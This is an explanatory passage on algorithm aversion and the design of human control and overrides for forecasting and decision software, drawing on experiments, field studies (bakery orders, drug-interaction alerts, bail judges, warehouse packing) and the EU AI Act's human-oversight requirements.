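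This problem affects the calculation more than it affects the experiments' main result. Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned people to the fixed or adjustable model and counted everyone's errors, including those of people who refused to use the model. The groups that could make changes were more accurate overall. The first round of the third study also provides a fair test of how much people's changes reduce accuracy, because people could not choose their method. Those who could change forecasts freely did significantly worse than those with the fixed model. Those who could change them by at most 10 points did only slightly worse, and the difference was not statistically significant.

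*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) also estimates, on the same task, how much denying people control reduces their use of an algorithm. The 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, chose whether to receive forecasts from an algorithm or from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the forecasts unchanged, while others could alter them as much as they liked. Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they could not change the forecasts, and 7 percentage points more often when they could.

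The average error rose from 17.4 points without changes to 18.0 with them, and the researchers decided at random who could make changes. This 0.6-point increase is less than the 1 point in the worked example, but greater use of the algorithm didn't make up for it, whereas in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments it did. Sele and Chugunova's participants were choosing between two equally accurate sources, so the accuracy gap in the formula was zero. Using the algorithm more therefore didn't reduce the error, and nothing offset any damage from the changes.

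In this experiment, letting people make changes increased their use of the algorithm and their confidence in the forecasts they submitted (48 out of 100, compared with 41 for people who could not make changes). It also made their decisions slightly worse.

Participants changed the algorithm's worst forecasts less often and by less than its more accurate ones, although changes to the worst would have helped most. They altered 60% of the forecasts that were wrong by at least 26 points and 64% of the rest. When they altered a forecast, they moved the badly wrong ones by 9.6 points and the others by 11.3. They had no facts that the algorithm lacked and did not learn the true scores as they went along, so they had little chance of recognising its worst mistakes. Professionals with better information might do better.

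Sele and Chugunova also checked whether people are better at correcting forecasts from a source they have chosen. Forty percent of the time, participants who could make changes received forecasts from the source they had not picked. Their changes were about as large and as accurate as when they got their choice. This makes selection less of a concern but doesn't rule it out, because nobody in the experiment could reject both sources and forecast alone.

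Where users' changes do a lot of damage, a designer could try to increase acceptance in other ways. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025, *Interaction Context is Key*) combined the results of experiments on remedies for algorithm aversion and found that changing the setting in which people use an algorithm worked best, with an average effect of 0.55 standard deviations. They recommend further tests of telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and of describing the task in more objective terms, neither of which would require anyone to alter a forecast.

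### Reactance or a wish to correct mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people are reluctant to commit to a model that is bound to make mistakes, and are more willing if they can change a forecast that looks wrong. They do not attribute their results to reactance, and they did not measure anger or perceived threats to freedom. In the first two studies, people were also free to reject the fixed model, and nobody pressed them to use it, so they may have refused it without feeling that anyone was limiting their choice.

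A wish to correct mistakes doesn't fully explain the results either. With a limit of 2 points, a person can remove at most 2 points from an error that averages 17.5. If people mainly wanted to correct mistakes, a limit of 10 should have attracted noticeably more of them, but it did not. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the outcome and cared much less about how much. This fits a wish for perceived control better than it fits reactance.

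People want the same control over human advice. In a further experiment with 2,014 participants, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some people a model's forecasts and others a previous participant's forecasts. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to 5 points raised use of the model's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and use of the person's from 21% to 41%. The two increases did not differ reliably, which is evidence against a special dislike of being bound by machines. It doesn't rule out reactance, since people also react against pressure from other people.

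The third study came closest to taking a freedom away, because half of the participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged for the first round. They were less satisfied, as reactance would predict. But more than 80% of them used the model again in the second round, and most of these chose a version they could change. Many might have abandoned the model if they had felt a strong urge to restore their freedom, so they apparently wanted a say in the forecasts more than they wanted to stop using it.

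To tell the explanations apart, a designer could give some managers a fixed forecast and others an adjustable one, then compare freedom-threat scores collected before the managers learn how many loaves sold. Similar scores would be evidence against reactance. The designer could also vary the forecast's accuracy and tell managers its true record. As the forecast approaches perfection, managers should feel less need to correct its mistakes but may still want control.

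### Real control or a token

If two points of adjustment attract almost as many people as ten, a designer may be tempted to offer as little control as possible, or even a fake control, such as a slider that doesn't affect the forecast. Gubaydullina and colleagues suggest that researchers could test the illusion of control, which might reduce aversion without making forecasts less accurate. They cite earlier work proposing that feeling in control may be enough, whether or not people really influence the algorithm. They did not test a fake control themselves because they did not want to deceive their participants.

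The study's results give little reason to offer users fake control, because real control did little harm to accuracy. Students who used the computer without any influence over it had an average error of €13.40, compared with €13.52 for students who could change its forecasts and €13.30 for those who could choose the weight.

A fake control would also mislead people about their part in the decision. A manager who moves the slider and sees a plausible number may feel responsible for an order they did not influence. If the manager later discovers the slider does nothing, they have good reason to doubt the rest of the software, including its forecasts, so a fake control is an unreliable way to increase acceptance of a tool people use every day.

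A designer can disclose the limits of a small but working control. Before choosing, participants in a study by Dietvorst and colleagues had to type out a sentence stating what they would be able to change. People who knew they could move a forecast by only two points still chose the model far more often than people who could not move it at all. The designer therefore doesn't need to exaggerate users' influence to get the benefit. The software could display, "You can change this forecast by up to 5 loaves."

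Disclosing a limit is honest, but it doesn't make the limit useful. If a festival will bring in 40 more customers, a manager who can add only 5 loaves to the AI's recommendation will run out of bread, even if she knew the rule in advance. Dietvorst and colleagues warn that tight limits may not improve accuracy when people have important information that the model lacks. The evidence that people tolerate limits comes from single sessions in which they had no such information. A manager who has seen a limit leave a shelf empty may be less tolerant.

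A limit like one tested in the first study would suit the bakery better. People who could change half of the forecasts by any amount were about as willing to use the model as people who could adjust all of them by up to 10 points. The bakery's software could let managers change the forecast by any amount on a few days each month. Managers could save these changes for festivals and school holidays, when they are most likely to have information that the software lacks.

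The designer can decide on how many days managers may change the AI's recommendation by comparing their past changes with actual demand. This comparison is harder for days when the bakery sold out, because sales of 80 loaves don't show how many more people wanted one. If large changes usually helped and small ones usually hurt, capping the size of each change would block the helpful changes and still allow the harmful ones.

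## Deciding whether the AI advises, drafts or acts

A manager who can change the software's answer still has to make the final decision, but a designer could give the software part of that work too. Suppose the software calculates that the bakery needs 12 sacks of flour by Friday. It could show that number and leave the manager to place the order. It could fill in the order form and wait for the manager to press "Send". Or it could notify the manager that it will send the order at six o'clock unless the manager cancels it.

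Suppose software recommends ordering 12 sacks of flour. If it only suggests or drafts the order, a manager who does nothing gets no flour. If it places the order unless stopped, the flour arrives even if the manager never reads the message. Acceptance will therefore look high for a system that acts by default, even among people who ignore it, and comparing its acceptance rate with the rate for suggestions would be misleading.

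### Levels of automation

Engineers call these arrangements levels of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) listed ten levels in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, starting with a person who does everything without a computer's help. They also split a task into four parts, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it. The bakery's software could fully automate counting the sacks and forecasting how fast they will run out, but leave the manager to send the order.

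Parasuraman and colleagues recommended choosing a level of automation mainly by its effects on the person, including mental workload, awareness of what is going on, complacency and loss of skill. They also considered the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. They reasoned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. For example, a manager who no longer orders flour has to check orders instead, which is a different and possibly duller job.

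Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, used a simpler scale with five levels, which they adapted from earlier work by Endsley and Kiris. Applied to the flour, it looks like this:

| Level | What happens at the bakery | If the manager does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | The manager works out the quantity and orders it. | No order |
| Decision support | The software suggests 12 sacks, and the manager places the order. | No order |
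| Consensual | The software prepares the order, and the manager approves it. | No order |
| Monitored | The software sends the order unless the manager cancels it. | 12 sacks arrive |
| Full automation | The software sends the order without involving the manager. | 12 sacks arrive |

If a manager misses the deadline for stopping software that acts by default, the software eliminates the manager's freedom to decide, in Brehm's sense, rather than only threatening it.

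### What people will pay to keep a decision

People may keep a decision because they expect to make it better than anyone else would. Researchers have to account for that expectation to find out whether people also want control for its own sake. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) did this by having quiz participants estimate how likely they and a partner were to answer particular questions correctly, then choose whether to bet on themselves or on the partner.

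Participants bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, but would have done so only 56.4% of the time if they had always taken the bet they thought more likely to pay. Overconfidence can't explain the gap, because the 56.4% figure is based on participants' own estimates, including any that were too high. To stay in control, they gave up an average of 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets.

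Owens and colleagues (2012) examined how the cost of control affected these choices in an earlier version of the paper, with 108 participants and $20 for a winning bet. Participants almost always took the better bet when the two chances of winning differed by more than 20 percentage points, and favoured themselves mainly when the chances were close. The most common premium was zero, though more than a quarter of participants paid something for control and a few paid to avoid it. Giving people more information about their partner did not clearly reduce the premium, so doubts about the partner are not an obvious explanation.

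For a designer, this suggests that people may not give up a decision for a slight improvement in accuracy, but might for a large one. But the premium could be different for AI, because the alternative in the quiz was another person. The premium also isn't evidence of reactance, since nobody pressed participants to bet on their partner.

Economists say that a decision right has intrinsic value if people want it beyond what it earns them. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) studied this value experimentally in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. Ferreira later compared three possible motives among people in France and Japan in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*: power, independence from others, and self-reliance. People in both countries valued control, but self-reliance was the only significant motive. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023) also found that people value making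 their own choices, though they differ substantially in how much.

If people want self-reliance, an approval button may not give them much of it. Participants who bet on themselves in the quiz had to answer the question, whereas a manager who presses "Send" has the final say over the order but has done little of the work.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

Someone who doesn't care about control for its own sake still has to judge whether the machine or the person will do better. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, studied this judgement in four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators chose between manual control and three automatic controllers, and during the task they rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

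Operators chose between automatic and manual control by comparing their trust in the controller with their confidence in their own skill. An operator with only moderate trust in a controller may still use it if they doubt their own skill, while an equally trusting operator who feels highly skilled may prefer manual control. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how operators used the controllers. Trust and self-confidence alone don't account for those figures, because part of the variation was explained by the biases, which matched operators' general attitudes to automation.

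A fault affected operators' trust over several trials, so a manager whose software orders the wrong flour may stay wary for a while after the designer has fixed the software. Operators also checked the controllers more often when they did not trust them, and automation that someone feels obliged to watch saves less work than the designer may expect.

Lee and See describe a related experiment by Lewandowsky and colleagues. Some operators could hand over a pump to an automatic controller, and others to what they believed was a second operator. The same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust was more closely related to delegation when operators thought they were delegating to a machine. When they thought it was a person, they were more likely to delegate if they believed others saw them as untrustworthy. This may be because operators felt they would share responsibility with a colleague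 but would be solely responsible when they used a machine.

Results from simulated plants don't always repeat. In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) used undergraduates to replicate Muir and Moray's 1996 pasteurisation study. Their participants used automatic control more than manual control, unlike those in the original. Comparing trust with self-confidence is useful, but a designer shouldn't use the old experiments to predict how many people will choose automation today.

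### How much autonomy developers accept

AI can now write, test and fix code, so software developers have to make the same choice as the plant operators. Choudhuri and colleagues asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role in their work over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. The researchers used the written answers to work out the highest level of autonomy each developer would accept for each task they mentioned. Three language models classified the 1,535 responses using fixed rules, and their results closely matched those of two researchers who checked a sample.

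In 74% of the responses, developers wanted at least to approve the AI's work before it took effect. In 10%, they would let the AI go ahead unless they vetoed it, and in 16% they would leave the task to it, so full automation was more popular than a veto. A veto may be unattractive because the person has to keep watching but no longer makes the decision. Some responses may also have been classified as full automation because a developer who wrote that AI should "handle" a task didn't think to mention a veto.

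The typical developer accepted AI drafts for coding, testing and infrastructure, but accepted only suggestions for design, planning and work with people. One developer wrote that mentoring is "a human thing that shouldn't be handed off to technology".

Developers were also less willing to let AI proceed without approval on tasks they identified with. Each standard deviation increase in identification was associated with 22% lower odds of allowing this. If 26% of developers would otherwise allow it, the share would fall to roughly 22%. Developers who felt more accountable for a task had 18% lower odds of letting AI produce the work at all, but accountability did not reliably predict whether they would let AI proceed without approval.

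Concerns about identity and accountability may call for different designs. A developer who enjoys solving a problem may want to do that part without the AI, while one who worries about being blamed may be satisfied if the AI helps find mistakes before they sign off.

Demanding tasks, by contrast, were associated with 20% higher odds of letting AI decide. This is understandable but risky, because people too busy to approve the work may also be too busy to notice when they should veto it. Choudhuri and colleagues recommend separating repetitive work from difficult work that builds judgement, so that people facing a deadline don't hand both to the AI. At the bakery, the manager could let the AI order the flour but still plan the Christmas range personally.

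None of these factors strongly predicts how much autonomy a particular person will accept. The measured features of tasks and developers explained about 7% of the variation in the autonomy people accepted. Adding other stable differences between individuals raised that to 49%. The designer would probably do better to let each manager choose the level of autonomy for each task than to set one level for everybody.

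### Approval and experience

Developers with more experience of using AI were more willing to let it decide, with 29% higher odds for each standard deviation of that experience. Experience in software engineering made no reliable difference. Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed each developer only once, so the result doesn't show that people stop insisting on approval as they get used to AI. People who were happy to delegate may have chosen to use AI more. The developers were also describing what they would accept, which may differ from what they do when an AI repeatedly asks for approval.

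To find out whether approval habits change, a designer would need to follow the same people over time. The bakery's software could record how often each manager edits, rejects or cancels an order, and how long they look at it first. Quicker approvals might mean that the drafts have improved or that the manager has stopped reading them, so the designer also has to check whether wrong orders are getting through.

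### From asking an AI to letting it act

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared advising, drafting and acting more directly. Its 121 participants first read three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. They then chose which adviser, if any, to use for new tasks, such as responding to a hostile public comment, donating to charity or screening job applicants.

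Participants rejected all three advisers in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of choices about letting one draft a message, and 38% of choices about letting one act for them. The questions about consulting and acting used the same six tasks, so the rise from 12% to 38% is good evidence that people object to the greater autonomy. The drafting questions were about replying to friends who wanted advice, so some of the reluctance to let an adviser draft may have come from the task. That would fit the developers' preference for limiting AI to suggestions when they deal with other people.

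People sometimes preferred to consult one adviser but use another for a task. Park and colleagues based the advisers on each participant's answers to a questionnaire about values. When choosing whom to ask about a dilemma, people most often picked the adviser that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. For new tasks, their preference shifted by 12.9 percentage points towards an adviser that shared their values and reached the decision those values favoured. People may enjoy being challenged by an adviser when they can still ignore it. The shift may also have occurred because participants had read the advisers' replies to the dilemmas but could only guess how each would handle the new tasks.

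These tasks were imagined, and Park and colleagues did not measure whether participants felt their freedom was threatened. Someone who refused to let an AI screen applicants might have felt a loss of control or expected the AI to do the job badly.

In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) tested how people weigh control against better results. Participants compared an algorithm with a human expert. Each either advised the participant, who made the final decision, or decided alone. The researchers also varied how good a result each one offered. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

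| Experiment | Increase in preference for the algorithm when participants had the final say | Increase when it offered a better result |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment (211 people) | 0.50 points | 2.40 points, for a 21% profit instead of 3% |
| Investment of a real £1 (210 people) | Not significant | 2.04 points, for a 21% profit instead of 3% |
| Imagined dating service (210 people) | 1.70 points | 1.30 points, for 95% accuracy instead of 75% |

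Control mattered much more in dating than in investing. People even preferred an algorithm that gave them the final say over a human matchmaker who decided for them, with an average score of 5.55. Schaap and colleagues suggest that choosing a partner is more closely tied to identity than choosing shares. This explanation would fit the developers' reluctance to give up tasks they identified with.

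The table doesn't show whether people generally value control more than accuracy in dating, because that depends on how much of each is on offer. A larger gap than 95% against 75% might have outweighed control. The investment with real money is also a weak test of how people would treat their savings, because only £1 was at stake. Even so, it is striking that people gave up earnings to control a quiz bet but did not reliably favour having the final say over an investment. The quiz let them rely on their own ability, whereas the investment only let them approve or abandon someone else's choice.

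### When autonomy is both useful and threatening

Greater autonomy can have opposing effects on what people think of an AI. *How Autonomy of Artificial Intelligence Technology and User Agency Influence AI Perceptions* (Oh, Nah and Yang) reports a survey of 297 people about AI applications they were using. People who considered their applications more autonomous reported a greater threat to their freedom and more reactance. They also considered the applications more personalised, and this cancelled out the negative association between reactance and their attitudes. The link between autonomy and the sense of threat was stronger among people who felt they had more agency.

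A designer who measured only whether people liked the software could therefore miss a problem. If the bakery's software began sending flour orders by itself, managers might like how well the orders suited their shop but resent not being asked, and their overall ratings might not change.

The survey can't show that autonomy caused the threat or the sense of personalisation. People who already felt pressured may have been more alert to what their applications did without asking. Highly autonomous applications may also send more notifications or collect more data, and either could annoy people. Everyone described software they still used, so the survey may have missed people who had abandoned an application because it did too much. It also measured attitudes, not whether the applications improved anyone's decisions. A designer could learn more by randomly assigning managers software that either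 drafts orders or sends them, then comparing freedom threat, wasted flour and shortages.

### Setting the level for each task

Requiring approval can prevent mistakes, but it takes time and causes trouble when people forget. It is worth more than a chance to cancel if:

extra mistakes caught × cost of a mistake > time spent approving × value of that time + forgotten approvals × cost of a missed order

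Suppose the bakery places 300 flour orders a year and the software gets three wrong. The manager would catch two of the mistakes if every order needed approval, but only one if the software sent orders unless stopped. If each mistake costs £90, requiring approval saves £90 a year. If each approval takes a minute and the manager's time is worth £15 an hour, the approvals cost £75. That leaves a saving of £15, but if the manager forgets to approve one order and the bakery runs out of flour, it loses £300 in sales.

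If a mistake cost £900, as it might with ingredients for wedding cakes, approval would be worthwhile even with the forgotten order. But the value of approval depends on the manager reading the drafts. A manager who approves them all without reading them spends five hours a year on approvals and catches no more mistakes than one who never cancels an order.

The sum leaves out the manager's wish to decide. That wish may not matter much when ordering flour, but a manager who takes pride in inventing new breads could reasonably keep choosing the recipes even if the software's choices sold slightly better. The software could suggest recipes on request and prepare ingredient orders for the manager to approve. It could also send routine flour orders itself, with time for the manager to cancel, unless the law requires a person to approve those orders.

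The designer could start flour orders at the approval level and offer to send them automatically after the manager has gone, say, two months without changing one. The manager should have to agree to the switch, because until then an order isn't sent if they leave the message unanswered. A manager who doesn't know that this has changed could ignore a message and buy 12 sacks of flour by accident.

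## Designing overrides for professional work

Wrongly cancelling a flour order leaves a bakery short of bread, but wrongly overriding a drug warning can harm a patient. Being unable to override a mistaken warning can also harm a patient. Employers of doctors, judges and warehouse staff have to decide how hard it should be to override the software, knowing that some of these people have information it lacks and others only think they do.

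A doctor prescribes an antibiotic for a patient on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Some antibiotics strengthen warfarin's effect and can cause bleeding, so the hospital's AI recommends a different one. The doctor may know that the patient is allergic to the alternative, or may have missed the warfarin in the notes.

### Five kinds of override

The hospital could let the doctor dismiss the recommendation with one click, ask for a reason first, allow changes only within a set range, require a pharmacist's approval, or allow no override. The likely effects are:

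| Override | Perceived control | Effort | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | High, because the doctor has the final say | One click | Allows every correction and every careless dismissal |
| With a stated reason | Fairly high, unless the doctor expects managers to use the reason against them | A few seconds for a menu, longer for typing | May make the doctor reconsider, but may also make a busy doctor accept bad advice |
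| Within a limited range | Moderate for small changes, low when the doctor wants a large one | Little | Prevents large mistakes but blocks large corrections |
| With a second person's approval | Lower, because a colleague can refuse | Two people's time, plus any wait | Catches some mistakes but can delay urgent decisions |
| None | Lowest | None on screen, though people may look for a way round | Prevents bad overrides but leaves the software's mistakes in place |

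In the forecasting experiments, letting people make small adjustments was enough for them to accept the algorithm, but being allowed to change the dose by 10% doesn't help a doctor who needs to prescribe a different drug.

Asking for a reason can improve the software as well as the decision. If many doctors answer "allergic to the alternative", the designer knows that the AI isn't reading the allergy records. An obstacle such as a password may slow a doctor down as much as a short menu of reasons would, but the hospital doesn't find out why the doctor disagreed. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, studied a Japanese hospital where doctors used a password to override alerts.

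Allowing no override is risky even when the software is usually right. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, mentions unsupervised pricing algorithms that listed a textbook at $23 million and thousands of other products at £0.01. Anyone looking at those prices would have corrected both mistakes, the second of which cost some small sellers up to £100,000.

Any obstacle will deter some good overrides along with the bad ones, so its value is roughly:

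(bad overrides prevented × harm from each) − (good overrides prevented × harm from each) − cost of the extra time

An obstacle can therefore greatly increase acceptance and still do more harm than good.

### A warning that was almost impossible to override

In a randomised trial published in 2010, Strom and colleagues tested an alert about prescribing warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can make warfarin more dangerous. The alert essentially prevented clinicians from prescribing the two together, according to *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a summary from the US health agency AHRQ. The alert followed a fixed rule and did not use AI, but an AI system could block an order in the same way.

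The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia to the new alert or to standard practice. They counted a case as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened in 111 of 194 cases with the new alert (57.2%) and 20 of 148 cases in the control group (13.5%).

The trial began in August 2006 and ended early, in February 2007. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, reported that the university's review board stopped it because four patients in the alert group had not received a drug when they needed it. Two were waiting for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. None of them came to harm, but according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, some of the delays lasted up to three days.

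If clinicians in the alert group had behaved like the control group, they would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders instead of 111. The alert therefore led them to drop roughly 85 more, with four known delays, or about one for every 21 of those orders. Whether the benefit outweighed the delays depends on how many of the 85 orders would have caused serious bleeding. The alert would have prevented about two serious bleeds if the figure were one in 50, and eight or nine if it were one in ten.

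The compliance figures don't separate orders clinicians were right to drop from orders patients needed. The trial's main measure counted it as a success when a clinician gave up on a prescription for more than ten minutes, even if the prescription was urgent. A hospital that wants to block dangerous orders therefore needs a fast way to approve exceptions, and has to check what happens to patients whose doctors give up on an order.

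### Too many warnings

A gentler alert causes fewer delays, but doctors may stop reading it. Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss warnings without much thought after seeing too many. Nasuhara and colleagues describe how too many drug-interaction alerts can lead doctors to override the important ones along with the rest. AHRQ adds that clinicians ignore many warnings, particularly those that seem clinically unimportant.

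Alert fatigue is different from reactance. A doctor who dismisses the fortieth alert of the day may have no time to read it, so reducing the number of alerts should help more than wording them more politely.

A high override rate can result from pointless alerts rather than careless doctors. Suppose a doctor sees 50 alerts a day and only two matter. A careful doctor would override the other 48, a rate of 96%. A careless doctor who dismissed all 50 without reading them would miss both dangers, but their override rate would be only four percentage points higher. If the hospital removed 40 of the pointless alerts, the careful doctor would override 80% of the remaining ten and the careless one 100%, making the difference easier to see. At 15 seconds an alert, the careful doctor would also save ten minutes a day.

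Alerts still seem to improve prescribing on the whole. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review from October 2025, covered 69 studies, mostly of alerts that interrupted the clinician. Almost all reported better prescribing, and most of those that followed patients reported better outcomes. Hospitals may be keener to publish successes, so the published evidence could be too favourable. The review also found one case besides Strom's trial where an alert appeared to backfire. Surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic courses for heart-surgery patients.

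### Overrides in shops and warehouses

Field studies of businesses show more clearly when workers depart from an algorithm and what it costs. In one, Kohei Kawaguchi developed an algorithm for a company that runs drinks vending machines around Tokyo. The algorithm automated experimenting with which drinks each machine sold, according to a summary by HKUST (2023), a university in Hong Kong.

The workers had an incentive to increase sales, but on average they were reluctant to follow the advice. Their main reason was the extra work, according to an earlier summary by HKUST (2022). This is plausible, since swapping the drinks takes work, and it suggests that they were reluctant because of the effort more than reactance. If so, the company could reduce refusals by recommending fewer changes or allowing more time for them.

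Workers were more willing to follow the advice of Kawaguchi's algorithm when it used their sales forecasts. This form of process control worked better than changing the inputs did in Cheng and Chouldechova's online experiment, perhaps because the workers knew their vending machines. But including a worker's forecast also tends to move the recommendation towards what that worker already wanted to do, which would increase acceptance even if the forecast didn't improve the recommendation. A designer would need to compare sales as well as compliance to find out whether the forecasts were useful.

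In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

That average combined opposite effects, since overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing and reduced it for mature and declining ones. This is probably because the tool has little sales data on a new product, so a merchant who talks to customers may have better information. The merchant has less to add once the tool has years of data. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* describes a similar pattern at another large retailer. Managers there improved forecasts by overriding the model selectively when past data were scarce or conditions were uncertain, but did harm when responding to pressure from others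 or to badly designed incentives.

The retailer in Kesavan and Kushwaha's study could therefore have done better with an override policy that varied by product than with a single policy for all overrides. For example, it could have allowed free overrides for parts introduced in the past year and asked for a reason for overrides on other parts.

At the Chinese company Alibaba, software told warehouse workers which items to pack in which box, and in what order, to fill each box as fully as possible. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) observed that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which made packing slower. The researchers distinguished two causes. In "information deviations", workers know something the algorithm doesn't and find a better solution. In "complexity deviations", workers can't or won't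 follow the instructions exactly, perhaps because a tight arrangement takes too long to get right.

Sun and colleagues used machine learning to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, then changed the instructions for those packages in advance instead of trying to make the workers more obedient. In a large field experiment that randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one, the new algorithm reduced switching to larger boxes from 29.5% to 23.8% of the targeted packages and cut their average packing time by 4.5%.

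Changing the instructions to suit workers would reduce overrides even if their attitudes stayed the same, so the lower switching rate doesn't show that they had come to trust the software. The time saved is better evidence that the new instructions improved the work. The result also shows that, instead of making overrides harder, designers can correct the recommendations that people predictably reject for good reasons. Copying every predictable override would be a mistake, though, because the car-parts merchants' habits with older products lost money.

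### Why most judges' overrides made decisions worse

Letting professionals freely override an algorithm can lower accuracy, even when they are experienced and take their decisions seriously. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before the case ended, and recommended release or detention. Judges could override it for any reason. They overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations, or 18% of all recommendations.

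Some of these overrides show only that a judge was more lenient or stricter than the algorithm. To separate strictness from accuracy, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

effect of overrides = misconduct rate among people the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share

Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 14 of those 80 (17.5%) then miss court or are arrested. If releasing the 80 defendants the algorithm scored as lowest risk would have led to only 12 such cases (15%), the judge's overrides added 2.5 percentage points to the misconduct rate.

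Nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues dealt with this by using the court's rotas, which assigned cases to judges almost at random within a shift, so different judges saw similar defendants but released different shares of them. The researchers looked at how misconduct changed as release rates approached 100% to estimate what would have happened if everyone below a given risk score had gone free.

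On average, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% made override decisions no better than random ones. The results were similar when missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes were measured separately, which makes it less likely that the apparently weak judges were pursuing a different legitimate aim.

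The more accurate and less accurate judges overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar-looking defendants, but they differed in how they used facts that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the more accurate judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the less accurate ones attached more to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, even though that memorable event was almost useless for judging the next defendant.

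Angelova and colleagues also built a second algorithm to imitate the judges' decisions, using only the facts available to the original algorithm. The more accurate judges outperformed their imitations, which suggests that they added useful information. The less accurate judges did worse than their imitations, so their extra information, or the way they used it, made their decisions less consistent.

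Giving override rights only to people who use them well would be difficult, because the study shows that such people are hard to identify. The two groups had similar years of experience, so seniority would be a poor test. Even with an average of about 610 cases per judge, the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to classify them reliably. A hospital that tried to rank its doctors after 20 or 30 overrides would mostly be measuring luck. Teaching everyone which facts are worth considering seems more promising, and Angelova and colleagues suggest it for the judges.

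Pressure is a poor substitute for skill because it can make professionals accept more recommendations without making their decisions noticeably more accurate. In a later study, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges' behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

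A recommendation can also change what people expect to happen to them if they are wrong. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The results are consistent with recommendations changing the consequences of certain decisions for judges, perhaps because a judge who follows one expects less blame if the defendant commits a crime. An employer who asks for a reason only when staff reject the AI's advice could create the same imbalance, since staff would have to defend only the mistakes they made by overriding it.

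### When software overrides people

In some workplaces and online services, software undoes people's work instead of giving them advice they can accept or reject. *Psychological Reactance to the Algorithmic Management of Online Expressions* (Gu, Yin and Rai, 2026) studies this on Wikipedia, where volunteers write the articles and automated programs called bots moderate some contributions. It covers more than 70,000 articles about US politics and 17 million versions of them, written by 2.89 million contributors between January 2001 and April 2010.

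After bots moderated content in areas contributors paid attention to, those contributors tended to write with more political slant, which Gu and colleagues interpret as reactance. The effect was stronger among people with stronger political biases and those whom bots had moderated repeatedly. It was weaker when the moderation concerned other subjects and among contributors with more experience of politically sensitive topics.

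This pattern fits Brehm's theory, but the study inferred reactance from what people wrote and could not measure anger or perceived threat in 2.89 million people. Heated political disputes could also explain the pattern by increasing both bot activity and slanted writing. The bots were also much simpler than current AI, and volunteers arguing about politics may respond differently from employees.

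For professional tools, the safest lesson is to watch for repeated blocks in a user's own speciality. A heart surgeon might accept a block on an unfamiliar skin treatment but resent several a week on heart drugs. Compliance figures for the blocked orders would not show this resentment, because the surgeon has to comply. It might show in other behaviour, such as how often the surgeon ignores the system's optional advice.

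### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will require some kinds of override in systems that it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in any particular situation, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

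Article 14 also covers automation bias, which it describes as a possible tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware of this tendency, especially when the system gives recommendations. A training session or an on-screen warning might make overseers aware of the bias without improving their decisions, so a designer who wants people to catch the AI's mistakes will have to do more than Article 14 explicitly requires.

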